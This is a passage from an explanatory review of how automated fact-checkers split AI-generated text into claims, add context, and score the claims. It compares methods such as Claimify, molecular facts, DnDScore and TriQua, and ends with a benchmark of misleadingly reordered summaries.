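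Linking gets harder when there is no Wikipedia page for each person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a PhD student. A checker would have to piece together the student's career from a LinkedIn profile and lists of publications, any of which might belong to someone else with the same name. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) tried something similar with 372 difficult pairs of author names from transportation research, each pair sharing a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, gave the same answer (same person, different people or unsure) for only 42% of the pairs. Both were confident of a match in seven cases, but they were wrong about one of them, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who are different people.

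### When the text has more than one reading

Nothing in the Hanley biography looks ambiguous. In other cases a reader can see that a sentence has two meanings but can't tell which one the author intended. Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson built, has a stage for detecting these sentences. It takes a question and its answer, divides the answer into sentences, and puts each sentence through three stages, each run by a language model:

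1. **Selection** keeps only what someone could verify. From a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number. It discards advice and speculation entirely.
2. **Disambiguation** looks for ambiguity in what is left and tries to resolve it from the question and the five preceding sentences.
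3. **Decomposition** splits the clarified sentence into claims that make sense when read alone.

In the first two stages, the model produces three outputs, and a sentence moves on only if it passes in at least two outputs.

The second stage looks for two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity is uncertainty about what a word or phrase refers to, such as "they", "the policy" and "next year" in "They will update the policy next year." Structural ambiguity occurs when the grammar allows more than one reading. Metropolitansky and Larson's example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or that it advanced renewable energy at Company A and sustainable agriculture at Company B. A splitter that assumes the first reading produces four claims. If the author meant the second, two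 of those claims are ones the author never made, and they may be false.

Structural ambiguity can also hide who is making a claim. Suppose a sentence reports that John stressed how much executives had supported him over the years, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The remark about mentorship may be John's own point, which a checker can compare with what he said, or the writer's interpretation, for which there is nothing to look up.

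The model decides whether the context settles the matter by judging whether a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation. If an earlier sentence explained that Company A builds solar panels and Company B helps farms use less water, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify would rewrite the sentence to match. If the text only called both companies "environmental pioneers", readers would have no basis for choosing, so Claimify would label the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extract nothing from it.

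When Claimify fills in missing context, it can put the added words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The splitter inferred these words from the question or the surrounding text, so they are less reliable than words in the sentence itself. If a checker rejects the claim because John was talking about another region, the brackets show that the mistake may be the splitter's and not the author's.

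This refusal to guess is unusual. Gunjal and Durrett, who reused the ambiguous biographies to test their molecular facts, have a model decide who is meant. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this method may introduce errors because it relies on the model's stored knowledge rather than on the text. *Follow the Entities* (2026), which describes a system for organising collections of documents, takes an approach closer to Claimify's. Its instructions for matching names to known entities tell the model to leave a name unresolved if the evidence doesn't distinguish between the plausible candidates.

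However, Claimify's test would not have flagged the Hanley biography. Readers would readily agree that it describes one man, so its sentences would pass the second stage and the splitter would produce the same misleading claims. D-FActScore assumes the obvious reading and tests whether any one person fits it, but it has no procedure for a sentence with two equally good readings. A checker needs both methods to catch both problems.

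### What a refusal leaves unchecked

Claimify discards a whole sentence even if only part of it is unclear. One sentence it discarded includes the phrase "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have announced the winner or created the winning project, but either way, a checker could have confirmed that the winning project was announced on that date.

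Another refused sentence cites CNN for the view that solar power is one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and adds that solar power could dominate the US electricity grid in as little as ten years. The sentence doesn't make clear when the ten years begin or whether the forecast is CNN's or the writer's. But CNN's general view of solar power is clear enough to check, and it also goes unchecked because the whole sentence was refused.

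Such refusals seem to be uncommon. Of Metropolitansky and Larson's 6,490 sentences, 9% were either ambiguous in this way or malformed, for example because key words were missing. About 8% were malformed, so only around 1% were well formed and still refused. The total number of refusals could be higher, because some malformed sentences may also have been ambiguous.

The reported results don't reflect this drawback. Claimify correctly identified whether a sentence contained a factual claim 91.8% of the time, the best of the six methods compared, but that test excluded the refused sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson also didn't measure how accurately the model detects ambiguity, which they list as future work. It could be refusing sentences that most readers would find clear, or choosing an interpretation for sentences it should have refused.

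Leaving out an ambiguous sentence can also raise an answer's score. Suppose an answer has ten sentences with one claim each. The evidence supports eight and contradicts one, and the last is too ambiguous to check. Leaving out the ambiguous sentence gives 8/9, or 89%, while counting it as unsupported gives 80%. The difference is small for one answer, but a developer who trained a model to maximise the first score would be rewarding vague sentences over clear ones that might be wrong.

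One alternative is to report the ambiguity. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a paper on evaluating summaries, adds a third verdict for sentences that an evaluator can't fairly call right or wrong, such as those with unclear pronouns or with separate events merged into one. A checker could also test each reading of an ambiguous sentence separately. Someone would then have to ask the author what the sentence meant only if the verdicts differed.

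## How much context should each claim carry?

A splitter that tries to repair an unclear claim can add too little context or too much. The claim "Dick Hanley died in 1970" doesn't specify which Dick Hanley. But if the splitter adds his date of birth and every team he worked for, the checker may reject a true claim because the checker's source leaves out one of the teams.

Researchers call this kind of rewriting decontextualization. *Get the gist?* (2023) attributes the term to a 2020 paper by Parikh and colleagues. Later work on fact-checking builds on the definition that Choi, Palomaki and colleagues gave in *Decontextualization* (2021).

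### Making a sentence stand alone

Under that definition, a reader must be able to interpret the rewritten sentence without any surrounding text, and read that way, it must have the same truth-conditional meaning as the original had in its context. A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is what has to be the case for it to be true. This excludes implicature, which is what readers take a statement to convey beyond what the writer strictly said.

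For example, Susan asks whether Croatia's national football team has ever won the World Cup. Jon replies that their best result so far was reaching the 2018 final, where they lost to France. A stand-alone version of Jon's sentence has to name the team and the tournament, but it doesn't have to preserve the implied answer that Croatia has never won.

Choi and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite sentences from Wikipedia, and sorted the edits into six kinds.

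| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or vague phrase | the copper statue | the Statue of Liberty |
| Complete a name | Meg | Megan "Meg" Griffin |
| Remove a linking word | For instance, Alaska could be… | Alaska could be… |
| Narrow a phrase | all fights | all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship |
| Narrow the whole sentence | *Shoplifters* won the Palme d'Or. | *Shoplifters* won the Palme d'Or at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival. |
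| Add background (optional) | Charles Darwin | Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist |

Removing linking words can harm fact-checking. If annotators remove "therefore", for example, the sentence reads better alone, but it no longer asserts that one thing follows from another, so the checker never sees that claim.

Roughly 60% of the Wikipedia sentences needed edits to stand alone, and 30% needed none. Annotators judged that the remaining 10% or so could not be fixed with small changes, often because they were part of a story. In a pilot study, news and literary texts were much harder to rewrite than Wikipedia.

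Annotators often rewrote the same sentence differently. For "the competition", one annotator wrote "the American Baking Competition" and another also explained that it was a reality television series. Choi and colleagues accept both versions. They also found that people looking for an answer to a question preferred the rewritten sentence, with its extra context, 730 times and the original 426 times. But a checker may have to verify unneeded background that a reader can skip.

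### Clear, but no longer than necessary

Gunjal and Durrett propose a rule for choosing among rewrites. Their molecular facts have to meet two criteria:

- **Decontextuality.** Read alone, the claim must mean what it meant in the answer, so it has to identify the people, events and circumstances uniquely. This is essentially Choi and colleagues' definition.
- **Minimality.** Among the rewrites that achieve this, the splitter should choose the one that the most documents support.

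Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of rewrites that meet the first criterion, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ the set of documents that fully support a rewrite $m$. The best rewrite is then

$$m^* = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Their main example is a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which says that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A splitter could describe her at three levels of detail:

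1. **"Ann Jansson"** is too little, because evidence about a namesake could support the claim.
2. **"Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer"** is enough to identify her. The checker has to confirm that a source is about the footballer, but most sources about her probably make that clear.
3. **A description that adds her date of birth (6 May 1957) and her club (Hammarby IF)** is too much. Many sources about the right woman won't mention her birthday, so they would no longer fully support the claim.

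The splitter may also have to choose between two descriptions of similar length, such as "a rugby player" and "a former player for North Queensland Cowboys" for Jason Martin. Suppose ten articles confirm some claim about him. If all ten call him a rugby player and four mention the Cowboys, the splitter should choose "a rugby player" because more articles support the claim with that description.

The formula is an ideal that can't be calculated, since nobody can count every document that supports a claim. It also can't choose between rewrites of a false claim, because no reliable document supports any version of it and every rewrite scores zero. The Jansson claim seems to be one of these cases, because the medal belongs to a namesake. In practice, a language model has to judge which details are short, distinctive and widely reported.

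### How the method adds context

Gunjal and Durrett use GPT-4 Turbo in two stages:

1. **Identify the ambiguity.** The model names the main subject of the claim and lists, from its own knowledge, other people or things with the same name. If there are any, it chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart. One worked example concerns two men called David Heyman, a film producer and the chairman of a public body. Both are British, so nationality wouldn't help, but occupation would.
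2. **Rewrite the claim.** The model receives the claim, the type of detail and the whole answer, and adds as little as it can. "He is best known for hosting CBS News Sunday Morning" becomes a claim about "Charles Osgood, the commentator", which rules out the psychologist Charles E. Osgood.

If the model knows of nobody else with the name, as with Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it adds no description.

They compared this method with three others. The first leaves FActScore's atomic claims unchanged. The second, simple rewriting, uses one prompt with instructions to complete names, replace pronouns and include context about the subject, while making minimal changes. However, the examples in the prompt add a lot of context. One changes "the victim" to "the Syrian refugee victim in the Almondbury Community School bullying incident".

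The third was the rewriting step from SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), one of the splitters in the BingCheck comparison. SAFE splits a text much as FActScore does, then uses a separate prompt, with the whole answer as context, to replace pronouns and other vague references. It changes claims the least of the three rewriting methods. In a test on biographies, the average claim grew from 7.6 words to 9.9 with SAFE, 15.0 with the molecular method and 15.6 with simple rewriting.

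### Can added context make a true claim fail?

The first experiment looked for claims that would fail only because of an added detail. Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from long ChatGPT answers and followed four steps:

1. Rewrite each claim with SAFE's prompt or the simple one.
2. Keep the rewrites that entail at least one other atomic claim from the answer as well as the original.
3. Ask a model to write an article that supports the answer's other claims but leaves out one of the added facts.
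4. Check whether the article supports the original claim but not the rewrite.

In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. An article can confirm the year without mentioning that the album is a compilation. The rewritten claim would then fail verification, and the reader would wrongly think the date was the problem.

The automated check flagged an extra fact in 3.9% of claims with SAFE and 13.4% with simple rewriting. Gunjal and Durrett read the flagged claims and judged the extra fact unnecessary in 43.8% of those from SAFE and 72.5% of those from simple rewriting, or 1.7% and 9.6% of each method's claims. Many of the other additions were needed, such as "In the US" before "all taxes must be paid by April 15".

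Even the lower rate adds up over a long answer. If errors are independent, about 23% of 15-claim answers would contain at least one such error with SAFE, and about 78% would with simple rewriting.

However, these rates count claims that could fail, because each article was designed to omit the crucial detail. Real sources will often include it. The experiment shows that careless rewriting can bundle facts together, but it left out molecular facts, so it doesn't show that the molecular method avoids the problem.

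### Does added context help with namesakes?

The second experiment used 726 claims from AmbigBio, Chiang and Lee's collection of AI-written biographies of people who share names. An automated checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and any supporting evidence came from the right person's page.

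| Method | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| SAFE | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |

All three rewriting methods did better than leaving the atomic claims unchanged. Most of the gain came from fewer errors on true claims that had matched the pages of several people with the same name. These errors affected 16.2% of the sample with atomic claims, 9.2% with molecular facts and 7.9% with simple rewriting.

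Simple rewriting had the highest overall accuracy, while molecular facts were best at catching unsupported claims. But the percentages imply that only 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported, and that molecular facts caught 45 of them, only six more than simple rewriting. Even the best method accepted more than 60% of the unsupported claims.

Adding detail also raised the share of claims that were true but matched nobody's page, from 1.8% with atomic claims to 3.9% with simple rewriting and 4.8% with molecular facts. If molecular facts were easier to confirm because they contain only widely reported details, their share should have been lower than that for simple rewriting, which produced slightly longer claims. The difference between the two is only about seven claims, but this experiment provides no evidence that minimality made checking easier.

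The evidence that molecular facts are more minimal comes from a separate check by hand of 25 claims.

| Method | Clear and minimal | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rewriting | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| SAFE | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Molecular facts | 13 | 6 | 6 |

Gunjal and Durrett conclude that their method strikes a balance between the other two. The counts fit that conclusion, and the gap between 13 and 4 is large even for such a small sample. But nearly half of the molecular facts still had one of the two faults, and 25 claims are too few to estimate how common those faults are.

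All the methods struggled where a biography switched from one namesake to another. In a further test with GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped sharply at the first claim about the second person's life. On that claim, SAFE and simple rewriting were less accurate than unchanged atomic claims, and molecular facts were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. A version of the prompt that listed the real people from Wikipedia did much better than all of these, so better information about which people exist may matter more than a better rewriting instruction.

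### What the method doesn't cover

The molecular method assumes that a claim has only one ambiguous name, usually its subject's. That assumption fits AmbigBio, but "John Smith met David Heyman in George Town" has three names that could each need a description. The evidence on namesakes also comes only from English-language biographies of people with Wikipedia pages.

Metropolitansky and Larson's objection to relying on the model's stored knowledge applies mainly to the first stage, where that knowledge determines whether the model looks for a description. The description itself should come from the answer. But if the model has no stored information about a second person with the name, it will treat the claim as unambiguous. This is most likely with little-known people, for whom a checker also has the most trouble finding the right evidence.

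Metropolitansky and Larson also object that the method forces the model to resolve every ambiguity, which is harder to answer. The rewriting prompt instructs the model to remove the ambiguity and gives it no alternative when the answer leaves unclear who is meant. By contrast, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* limits the model to the question and the surrounding text, and instructs it to return "Cannot be decontextualized" if several reasonable meanings remain.

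Names are also only part of the missing context. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to everyday questions and found 12.7% of them incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 38% had an ambiguous name or term, 51% had lost a condition and 6% had lost one side of a comparison. For example, the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more had lost the condition "if the demand for gold as jewelry were to disappear", which a method that only looks for namesakes would not restore.

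They added a step in which three language models look for incomplete claims and another prompt repairs any claim that at least one of them flags. Together, the models found 89% of the incomplete claims that people had identified, but they also flagged many that people considered complete. The researchers were not worried about this, because a rewritten claim can still be correct. By Gunjal and Durrett's standard, though, an unnecessary rewrite can do harm if it gives the checker more to confirm.

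### Choosing the right words to add

A claim often needs only a few extra words to make sense on its own. Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025), in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, found that human rewrites in Choi and colleagues' dataset needed an average of six extra words from contexts averaging 137 words. Before rewriting, their system therefore divides the text into short units, identifies the unclear ones, and selects the parts of the context that would clarify them. With GPT-4o, it selected an average of 23 words.

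The benefit was small. On a measure of similarity to human edits, GPT-4o scored 0.485 with the full context, 0.488 with the selected words, and 0.499 when the system also clarified the unclear units one at a time.

Selection doesn't guarantee a minimal claim either. One of their examples of a good result starts with a sentence about JJ, who handles contact with the media and local police for an FBI team. The rewrite adds that she works mostly out of police stations and field offices and joins the team on raids. This gives a checker two more facts to confirm, but the rewrite still leaves out her full name.

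How researchers measure a rewrite can also encourage extra words. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, rewrote evidence sentences from the fact-checking site PolitiFact so that they could stand alone. This made the evidence easier to find, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on a measure of how high the first relevant result ranks. Their prompt follows Gunjal and Durrett's advice on minimality, but their faithfulness score pulls in the opposite direction. For one rewrite, it is

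$$\text{score} = P(\text{rewrite entails original}) \times (\text{share of the rewrite's words that are new})$$

The second factor is meant to stop a model from scoring well by copying the original. Suppose the original is "He took office in 2019." If the rewrite only replaces "He" with "Volodymyr Zelenskyy", two of its six words are new, so it can score at most 0.33. The example from Sahitaj and colleagues also adds "as President of Ukraine" and "May", so seven of its 11 words are new and it can score up to 0.64. Adding the month raises the maximum score, even though readers don't need it to know who took office.

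*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context but separates it from the main claim. The paper gives the example that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. TriQua stores the population as the core claim and the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker receives all three together and marks which part is wrong. If only the year is wrong, the claim scores 2/3, whereas a single sentence containing all three parts would score zero.

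On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points out of 100, depending on the model. VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers inside its claims, was off by 8.7 to 9.0 points. When the researchers scored each TriQua claim as a whole, without partial credit, the error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. This favours partial credit, but the human scores were based on small atomic claims, which gave an advantage to methods that count small units.

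Comparing rewrites with claims that people have approved penalises both too much and too little context. In *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five splitters this way on sentences from Wikipedia biographies in four languages. An adapted version of Claimify did best, especially when a claim had to contain exactly the same information as a reference. However, the annotators made the reference claims by correcting machine-written drafts, apparently from the Claimify pipeline, which could have biased the result in its favour.

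Restoring context can also make claims repetitive. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a system in which some claims became highly redundant after a model made each one self-contained, so a later step removes the repeats. Without that step, the same fact could count several times in an average score. A longer claim also makes it unclear which part the checker should judge. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) raise this problem in *DNDSCORE*, which tests the molecular method combined with splitting.

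## Once context has been added, which part of the claim is being checked?

A claim with added context contains several facts, so a single verdict on it can be hard to interpret. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with an error-filled biography of Quentin Tarantino, which calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. He is an influential director, but he wasn't born until 1963. The sentence's score depends on when the context is added.

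| Method | Claims to check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director (true). He worked in 1930s cinema (false). He was highly influential in directing (true). | 2/3 |
| Split, then add context | The same three claims, each now naming Tarantino and mentioning the 1930s (all false). | 0/3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker (true). He was an influential director (true). He worked in 1930s cinema (false). He was highly influential in directing (true). | 3/4 |

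In the second row, one wrong date hides two correct facts. In the third, the splitter expands "He" to "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker" and then extracts that description as a claim. The biography's opening sentence already calls him an American filmmaker, so the score counts the fact twice, and could count it again for every later sentence that gets the same description.

Repetition can greatly change a score. Suppose ten sentences each make one new claim, all false, and each also repeats the same true description. Counting the description every time gives a score of 10/20, or 50%, while counting it once gives 1/11, or 9%. If the description were false and the new claims true, repetition would lower the score instead.

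A splitter can also repeat information without adding any context. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example from SAFE, which split a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three.

### Showing the checker both versions

DnDScore, the method Wanner and colleagues propose, gives the checker the source document, the bare claim and the version with context. The checker judges only the bare claim and uses the longer version to interpret it. For "He was a director", the longer version would identify "he" as Tarantino, but the checker would not have to confirm anything about the 1930s.

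Adding context can make a claim harder to support as well as easier. A checker accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor", which is true of *Friends*. The longer version showed that the sitcom in the biography was *The Matt Payne Show*, in which Perry did not appear, and DnDScore rejected the claim.

In another case, the bare claim was that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The longer version gave him a real name that belongs to a different wrestler. The checker rejected that version, but DnDScore accepted the bare claim because the name wasn't part of what was being checked.

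A checker without this instruction may also overlook an error in the added context. One such checker accepted the statement that Prince Daniel, "a sibling of Prince Carl Philip", belongs to the Swedish royal family. Wanner and colleagues present this as a case where context helped, because the bare claim had failed. But Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the checker seems to have judged the main claim and ignored the added detail. In the wrestler's case, by contrast, a wrong detail made the whole claim fail.

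*VeriTrail* (2025) describes a system that takes the opposite approach. It also splits a claim into parts, but the checker judges the whole claim and uses the parts only as context. For example, the claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of an expansion into healthcare is not fully supported if the company bought them but not as part of that expansion.

### How much the order changes the score

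Wanner and colleagues compared three orders for splitting text into claims and adding context, using the same biographies, which were generated by 12 language models that are now old. When adding context was a separate step, they used Gunjal and Durrett's molecular-facts prompt. The joint method uses a single prompt to produce each bare claim along with a version that includes context. A small Llama model with access to Wikipedia checked the claims.

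| How the claims were made | Bare claims alone | Claims with context alone | DnDScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% | – | 41.5% |
| Split, then add context | 33.0% | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Add context, then split | – | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Both at once | 35.9% | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The first two columns are FActScore results. DnDScore used the original sentence as context in the first row and the rewritten sentence in the third.

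The average score on the same text can range from 33.0% to 61.5%, so two developers who used different methods could not sensibly compare their models' scores.

The 33.0% is probably too low. With the joint method, adding context changed 16.3% of all verdicts from false to true, and nearly half of those changes involved replacing a pronoun. The checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same statement when it named Susan Sarandon. The checker's prompt named the subject of the biography in both cases, so a stronger checker might have identified who "she" was.

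Repeated context explains only a small part of the differences. Filtering out duplicate claims lowered the score for adding context first from 44.6% to 40.9% under FActScore and from 61.5% to 59.2% under DnDScore. The filter missed some repeats, including several versions of the claim that Dr. Dre was a rapper, so the effect of repetition is probably somewhat larger.

### Is the higher score more accurate?

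The scores differ on the biographies, but it is unclear which is closest to the truth because nobody checked those verdicts by hand. The only human check used 100 claims from a second dataset of AI answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Wanner and colleagues chose claims whose verdict changed when they added context, and an annotator judged them without seeing the automated verdicts.

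The annotator agreed with the verdict on the bare claim 16% of the time, with the verdict on the longer version 77% of the time, and with DnDScore 76% of the time. This is good evidence that when context changes a verdict, the new verdict is usually better. It doesn't show that giving the checker both versions is better than giving it the longer one alone.

The sample also leaves out every claim whose bare and longer versions got the same verdict. With the joint method, DnDScore averaged 90.8% on this dataset, compared with 77.9% for the longer claims alone. Some of the additional passes may be claims that failed in both versions, which the human check didn't cover. Some answers come with randomly chosen reference documents, which would normally support few claims, so an average above 90% looks suspiciously high.

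One possible explanation is that the checker treats the context as evidence. The context comes from the answer being tested, so it usually repeats the claim being checked. The checker's instructions are to answer "based on the given reference document and context", with no warning that the context might be false. A checker could therefore accept the claim that Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema because the context contains it. This didn't happen in the Matthew Perry case, but Wanner and colleagues didn't measure how often it does.

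The changes in verdict fit this explanation but don't prove it. About 3.3% of the biography claims passed when bare and failed with context. DnDScore changed only 0.5% of verdicts from true to false, so it accepted at least five in six of those claims. Some are probably like the wrestler's, where the bare claim is correct and the added detail is wrong. Others could be true only of a different person or sitcom, and catching those is one of the main reasons to add context.

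Wanner and colleagues treat this pattern as a strength in the wrestler's case, but in an appendix they call it the only situation where DnDScore may introduce an error. Ignoring the wrong detail is right if the splitter invented it, but if the detail was in the answer, ignoring it is safe only when another claim on the list covers it.

The version of DnDScore that adds context first has the highest average, 61.5%, but it also ranks the models differently. It gives InstructGPT 70.2% and ChatGPT 69.6%, while the other three versions put ChatGPT ahead by five to seven points. FActScore on bare claims puts ChatGPT eight points ahead, and human annotators in the original FActScore study, who may have seen different biographies, put it almost 16 points ahead. This reversal is a reason to distrust the 61.5% average in particular.

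### Giving each detail its own verdict

DnDScore leaves the added details out of the verdict. If the format of the claims allows it, another option is to check the details and record a separate result for each.

Each VeriScore claim is a sentence that describes one event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." The founding, the year and the place all need support, or the claim fails. When annotators compared 320 such claims with search results, they found 55% supported and 3% contradicted. Another 40% had at least one part that the results neither supported nor contradicted. A claim can therefore get no credit even if most of it is right and nothing in it is known to be wrong.

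In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) use triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. They argue that triples separate facts more cleanly than short sentences, which have unclear boundaries and often overlap. In their tests, triples did better than both full and short sentences. Replacing full sentences with shorter ones lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, which they attribute partly to overlap. However, the human labels they used were for triples, which may have favoured that format.

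TriQua, the system from Liu and colleagues that marks a main claim and its qualifiers separately, stores the main claim as a triple. The qualifiers can give a time, place, condition, cause, source or other limit. A claim with $m$ qualifiers counts as $m+1$ units, and the score is

$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported units}}{\text{number of units}}$$

The claim about France's population has three units: the figure of 64.5 million, the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. The full example also includes the statement that France is in Europe, which is a fourth unit. The table shows how the three formats would score both sentences together.

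| What is wrong | VeriScore | RefChecker | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the year | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the population figure | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

RefChecker turns the year and the exclusion into separate triples about "France's population of 64.5 million". If that figure is wrong, all three triples about the population fail. TriQua's qualifiers don't repeat the figure, so if the checker lists only the figure as wrong, the other two parts still get credit. But it is hard to see how "2026" can count as correct if France doesn't have 64.5 million people. A checker might reject the qualifiers too, but the scoring rule doesn't require it.

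TriQua also counts repeated units only once. In one example sentence, the footballer Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, and the system attaches the club to both. This produces four units from three facts, so the score counts the club once.

Merging works here because "played for Corinthians" means the same thing both times, but a repeated date may not. If an answer includes "married in 2019" and "retired in 2019", the two qualifiers are identical but apply to different events, so one could be wrong while the other is right.

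### How close TriQua comes to human scores

These were the results on the 157 ChatGPT biographies with the largest Qwen3.5 model. The error is the average distance from the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.0821 | 0.893 |
| RefChecker | 0.0847 | 0.892 |
| TriQua, counting repeats separately | 0.0850 | 0.891 |
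| VeriScore | 0.0895 | 0.878 |
| TriQua, all-or-nothing | 0.0920 | 0.882 |

TriQua's lead over RefChecker is about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to matter much on its own. TriQua had the lowest error with all five models tested, and its lead was largest with GPT-OSS-120B (0.0785 against 0.1006). But when it counted repeats separately, its error was slightly higher than RefChecker's with all three Qwen models. Much of its advantage with those models seems to come from avoiding double counting rather than from the qualifiers.

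Partial credit makes a bigger difference. Scoring each claim as a whole raised TriQua's error by 0.010 to 0.018, depending on the model.

However, the human scores also count atomic claims. If an annotator splits the statement about France into three facts and marks one wrong, the human score is automatically 2/3. The comparison therefore can't show whether 2/3 is a fair score for a statement with the wrong year.

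### When the wrong detail is the important one

Partial credit seems reasonable for many mistakes. If an answer correctly says who founded a company and where, but gets the year wrong, a reader has still learned something true. But an example in TriQua's instructions shows how the rule can go wrong.

The example defines a convex function as one where the straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. TriQua stores "A real-valued function is called convex" as the main claim and the rest as a condition. If an answer says "below" instead of "above", it defines a concave function, so the definition is completely wrong. But if the checker marks only the condition as wrong, the score is still 1/2.

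The half mark gives credit for a main claim that the answer never stated. This makes more sense when the added context is a time or place than when it is a condition, because a sentence with a condition may not imply the main claim. For example, saying that France had 64.5 million people in 2026 implies that France had that population at some time, but saying that a function is convex under some condition doesn't imply that functions are convex in general.

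TriQua avoids a similar problem with negation and uncertainty. Its instructions keep words such as "not", "can" and "may" inside the main claim, so an answer that denies a statement can't get credit for making it. But conditions and exceptions become separate qualifiers.

The qualifier may matter most, even when the main claim follows from the sentence. Suppose an answer says that a drug cured a disease in human patients, but the study was in mice. The main claim, that the drug cured the disease, passes and the qualifier fails, so the statement scores 1/2 even though it would badly mislead a patient who relied on it.

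Metropolitansky and Larson's test, which asks whether adding context changes the verdict, can't separate serious errors from minor ones here. Any false qualifier attached to a true claim changes the verdict, whether the error is a founding date off by a year or a mix-up between mice and people. Someone would have to decide which details matter for the question.

One option is to use both rules. A developer tracking average quality could give partial credit, while a reader deciding whether to rely on a statement could treat it as unsupported if any part fails, and use the checker's list to see which part failed. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues need one verdict on a short claim, they reject it if any part fails.

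TriQua also treats causes as qualifiers. It could store the sentence about Mount Fuji and Tokyo as a claim about the city's population, with the mountain's height as the reason. A checker that tests whether the height explains the population would reject the reason and score the sentence 1/2. But both facts are true, so a checker that only looks for evidence of each one could give the sentence a full score.

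## How can claims that are true and complete in themselves mislead together?

A careful splitter can turn the "because" in the sentence about Mount Fuji and Tokyo into a claim, but many misleading texts contain no such word. Every sentence in them is true, keeps its qualifiers and names the right people, and the false impression comes from the order of the sentences or from which facts appear side by side.

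### How order suggests time and cause

Zheng and colleagues give an example with three events. Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and Amy later went to the movies with John. A misleading version puts Amy's trip to the movies first, then Mike hitting her, then the breakup.

Readers of the misleading version will probably infer that the events happened in the order of the sentences, because stories usually run forward in time. They may also infer that each event helped cause the next. Amy's evening with John then seems to have provoked Mike's violence, which shifts some of the blame to her. The text states none of this. Linguists treat such inferences as a kind of implicature.

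FActScore would give both versions 3/3, because a splitter would extract the same three claims from each and the order of the claims doesn't affect the score. Adding context helps with namesakes and lost conditions, but "Mike hit Amy" is already complete, so it doesn't help here unless the splitter also adds the implied timing. A checker could then reject "Mike hit Amy after she went to the movies with John".

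A text can tell events out of order without misleading readers. "Amy went to the movies with John, months after Mike had hit her" starts with the later event, but "months after" makes the order clear. A checker therefore has to work out what order a reader would infer, not just compare the order of the sentences with the order of the events.

### A benchmark of reordered stories

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie, named after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to create a new meaning. It has 1,303 source texts (637 literary texts and 666 television series transcripts), each with an accurate summary. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

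GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in chronological order and retold them in four wrong orders, which ranged from easy to extremely hard to spot. A good evaluator, given the source, should score the accurate summary above the reordered ones. The benchmark also includes versions that change the storytelling but not the meaning, for example by using flashbacks. The evaluators scored these about the same as the originals.

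The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. For $n$ events,

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

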